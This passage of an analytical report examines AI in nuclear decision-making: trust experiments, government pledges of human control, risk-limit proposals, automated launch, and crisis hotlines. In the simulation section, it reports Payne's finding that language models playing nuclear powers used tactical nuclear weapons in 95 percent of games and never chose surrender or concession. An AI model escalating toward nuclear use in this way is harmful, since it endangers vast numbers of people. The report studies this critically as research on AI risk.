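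These results weaken the idea that soldiers will simply do what a machine recommends. They also suggest that an officer might dismiss an AI system's correct finding that an alarm is false, a danger that gets less attention. However, some participants who kept their answers may have been confident in their own eyesight rather than distrustful of AI. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, and they cannot prove that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results.

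The two experiments also built trust in different ways. Participants in the thesis experiment watched the AI succeed, while the cadets only read that it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. Watching a system succeed may be more persuasive, and it is closer to what an officer at a warning center would experience over several years.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, ran a simulation with no human players. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

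Tactical nuclear weapons, designed for targets on or near a battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened in only three games. In two of those, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated it. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure how much of the change was due to the deadline.

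The deadline meant that a losing position would soon become final, but it did not give GPT-5.2 less time to think. The result is therefore closer to prospect theory's prediction that people facing a loss will gamble, and it does not support what Loehrke says about time pressure.

The rules also favored aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Some instructions included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. The 95 percent figure therefore describes how three models, all since replaced by newer ones, played a particular game, and is not an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. No people played the same game for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study, co-written by Trinkunas, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China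 crisis.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, mentions the 95 percent figure but still wants the US military to use AI advice. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) agrees that people must make the decisions, but thinks models could help them understand how an adversary might respond. He imagines a conventional American attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on the Guam base and a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

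Planners have to guess at China's response anyway, and a model might produce one they had overlooked. Peters argues that if AI can predict responses better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". But that is very hard to test. Nobody can check a 10 percent forecast of a nuclear attack on Guam against similar cases, because there are none. Researchers could test a model on conventional crises, but a model that did well on those might still do badly on nuclear ones. Human experts' forecasts can't be checked either, though experts may be more likely to admit that they are guessing. Exact percentages could give a commander the same false confidence that VRYAN may have given Soviet leaders. A list of possible responses, with reasons but no percentages, would keep much of the benefit.

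Payne's view is closer to Peters's than a reader might infer from the 95 percent figure. He also considers AI simulation a powerful tool for studying crises, as long as researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

That calibration is hardest for the most important decision, whether to launch, because no nuclear-armed great power has used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another. People who choose to launch in a survey know that nobody will die. Payne notes that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and suggests that language models may lack anything like it. Fear could make a real president examine AI advice more carefully than a survey participant would. But a president who has only a few minutes to decide, and has received accurate reports from the same system for years, might find its advice harder to question. The simulations also leave out much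 of what slows real crises down, such as the advisers who stopped Trump's evacuation tweet and the American diplomats who worked to end the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025.

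## Would keeping humans in control of launch decisions be enough?

Keeping humans in control of launch decisions would probably not be enough. If a president orders a strike because an AI system misread a sensor, a human has still made the decision. Governments have nonetheless made human control their main answer to the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems. Their commitment rules out a machine launching on its own, which is worth doing, but it does not cover where a president's information comes from or how long anyone has to check it.

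### What governments have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not legally binding, and it covers only the final decision.

The United States made a broader promise earlier, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when it said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include the work of a radar operator or an intelligence analyst. France, Britain and the United States used similar words in a joint paper that year.

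President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would cover conventional weapons too, but Bessent's reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, and a human could be "involved" without being in control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

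Other governments' promises are vague too. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement that humans should control nuclear decisions, but states have not clearly defined which actions that includes.

### What the person in the loop may not control

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Loehrke's co-editor Herbert Lin imagines an extreme case in which a fully automated chain starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human still makes the decision, but knows nothing about the situation except what the system has reported.

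A more likely problem is that leaders will not know AI was involved. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led early Pentagon work on AI, saw no evidence that any state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) considers its use in neighboring systems "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and a huge number of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into them. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarize reports of Russian submarine movements, and a colleague might copy the summary into a briefing for the president without mentioning the model.

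Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, and wants senior leaders to see the results. Disclosure would take little effort, but a president still wouldn't know how far to trust the assessment. Disclosure might also lead some officials to dismiss accurate advice, as the West Point cadets often did.

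Saltini and Pan think promises of human control may offer only an "illusion of safety". They want governments to set a maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power plants. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of a reactor's operation. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year for an accidental nuclear launch.

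To estimate the risk, analysts would list the events that could start an accident and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Automatic checks miss 1 in 1,000 of these reports, and officers miss 1 in 1,000 of the ones that get past the checks. The yearly risk is then:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10,000,000

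That is at the suggested limit. But if the officers have learned to trust the automatic checks, they might miss 1 in 10 of the false reports that reach them. The risk would then rise to 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit, with the same number of humans in the loop.

The method can reveal a weak safeguard, but its answer depends on numbers that nobody has. Engineers can test a reactor's valves thousands of times, but officers have almost no experience with false warnings of nuclear attack that look real. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques handle human and organizational failures poorly. They also accept that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

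### Lin's five principles

Lin offers five principles for using AI with nuclear weapons. They are his own, and Loehrke did not sign them.

Lin's first principle is that humans should remain the most important part of nuclear command and control. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to "in the loop". Nobody has defined "meaningful" precisely, but the word at least makes people ask what the human is supposed to do. His second principle is to judge AI together with a country's weapons and plans, because a false warning is more dangerous when a country has to launch quickly.

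His third principle is that governments should not count on international agreements to limit AI in nuclear systems, because nobody could verify compliance. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they cannot show what a computer is doing. Inspectors would have to examine the code running on it, which a determined government could disguise. Saltini and Pan also see no simple way to verify promises of human control.

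Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research center, is more hopeful about cooperation in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now would stay relevant for years. Commercial standards and testing practices are also partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programs. These are good reasons to think governments could write a useful agreement, but Lin's problem of detecting cheating remains.

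Lin's fourth principle is that countries should limit their own use of AI. He considers an application less risky if:

- mistakes would do little harm;
- businesses already use something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against a clear right answer;
- the rest of the system can work without it;
- there is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

Using AI to predict when a missile part will wear out does well by these standards, but using it to determine for a president whether an attack is under way does badly, because a mistake could start a war and there are only minutes to review the answer. Peters's proposal to forecast China's response to an American strike falls in between, because planners could study the forecasts well before a crisis but could not check them against a right answer.

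The fifth principle is to use AI to strengthen human control where possible. For example, AI could help identify people who should not have access to nuclear weapons, or recognize authorized staff by the way they walk.

### Why a government might automate anyway

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is often hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader could try to make the threat more believable by giving up the ability to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could remove that ability. If a computer will launch as soon as an enemy crosses a stated line, the enemy can't count on the leader backing down.

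The Soviet Union built something close to this for defense. If its Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the country's leaders, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead, but a human still had a role.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested an offensive version on more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that a human would control the launch, and others read that a system would launch automatically if it detected NATO intervening. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would carry out the threat, and made the legislators nine points more likely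 to support backing down.

On average, the legislators did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have felt less certain about what would happen and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. The sample is small, and if about half the legislators read each version, nine points is only around five people.

Survey respondents were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies of that without revealing the code, and it would have a reason to bluff. Secrecy would therefore make it hard for a government to prove either that it has automated its launch decisions or that it hasn't.

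Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate launch decisions. An automated system could malfunction or let hackers start a war, and nobody could call off a mistaken launch by changing their mind. They recommend a legally binding ban, written into each country's own law, although they admit that verification may be impossible. They also want nuclear powers to strengthen their ability to retaliate after an attack, since countries that fear losing their leaders or weapons in a first strike have the most reason to automate.

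### The book's remedies when the AI is wrong

In the closing chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, Loehrke, Trinkunas and Lin also favor giving leaders less reason to hurry. They were thinking mainly of social media, but some of their recommendations would help with faulty AI advice too.

The most useful step is to end the requirement for launch on warning or remove the silo-based missiles. The president could then wait out an apparent attack before deciding how to respond. An enemy that knew this would have less reason to try a surprise attack. Without the silo-based missiles, the United States would have to rely on its submarines and bombers, though Trinkunas and colleagues do not explicitly call for more reliance on submarines.

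Waiting exposes a false alarm whatever its cause, because if no warheads have arrived after half an hour, the warning was wrong. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working US command computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape imitates everything the sensors would report. That depends on where the AI gets its data, since one connected directly to the satellites and radars might have registered that they were detecting nothing. A president who could wait would not need to know which kind of AI had given the warning.

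Some of the pressure would remain even without silo-based missiles. A president might still fear that an attack would kill the country's leaders or cut their communications before they could respond. AI could also make submarines easier to find, as the chapter warned, and waiting would then look riskier again.

The chapter also recommends that more than one person approve any nuclear strike. People differ in how readily they use mental shortcuts and how easily others can manipulate them, so a second person might catch the first one's mistake. Under Betts and Waxman's proposal, the secretary of defense would certify that there was a military need for the strike, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This could stop an impulsive president, but it would offer less protection against bad AI advice if all three officials read the same summary, because one error could mislead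 them all. The secretary and attorney general would need to see the original data or hear from analysts who had worked separately.

Another recommendation is to assign senior leaders "information assessment teams". These specialists in information warfare tactics would help leaders judge material from outside official channels, including social media. Trinkunas and colleagues think protecting a few leaders is more practical than trying to shield the whole public, an effort people might attack as partisan. But bad AI advice would probably arrive through official channels. To catch it, the teams would also have to ask which official assessments used AI and whether seemingly separate reports came from the same data. Shanahan's disclosure rule would help them do that. The teams could be valuable in a crisis that lasts several days, like the India–Pakistan conflict of 2025, but would have little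 time to help during a missile warning.

The remaining recommendation is to change how social media companies make money. They profit from keeping people on their platforms, so they have little reason to show users accurate information that they dislike. Because the US Constitution protects free speech, it is hard to regulate what people post, so Trinkunas and colleagues suggest regulating the business model instead and making the sources of posts clearer. They leave open which business model would be profitable and spread less false information. Even a successful reform would not correct a faulty AI warning. At most, a president who had seen fewer false stories about a rival might be more likely to doubt the warning.

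### Calling the other side

On its *Nuclear Weapons* web page, the Stanley Center, Loehrke's employer, recommends learning from hotlines, nuclear risk reduction centers and incidents-at-sea agreements, all of which it calls effective. The page is unsigned and gives the center's position, not necessarily Loehrke's.

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so that their leaders could exchange messages directly. A leader can use it to explain an accident or ask about a suspicious event. It is less useful for checking whether an attack is under way, because a leader who had ordered one would probably deny it. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

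The nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow exchange routine notices, including advance notice of some missile launches. These notices make either side's officers or software less likely to mistake a test for an attack. They can't prevent false alarms that occur when nothing has been launched, such as the one Petrov faced or the one caused by the training tape. The centers also depend on agreements that require countries to send notices, and one of these, the New START treaty on US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

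The US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 set rules for warships and military aircraft operating near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks. Such rules can prevent a collision or a threatening maneuver from starting a crisis, but they don't address false missile warnings.

The United States and China have begun to plan similar arrangements for AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that American and Chinese security experts had warned earlier that month that if an AI system interfered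 with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other without limiting their weapons. These measures have no means of enforcement or verification. That lack matters less for a communication channel than for a ban on certain uses of AI, because each government can tell whether the other answers. But the government receiving the call may need time to find out what its own systems have done, and the caller needs time to judge the reply. A president who does not have to launch on warning is much more likely to have that time.
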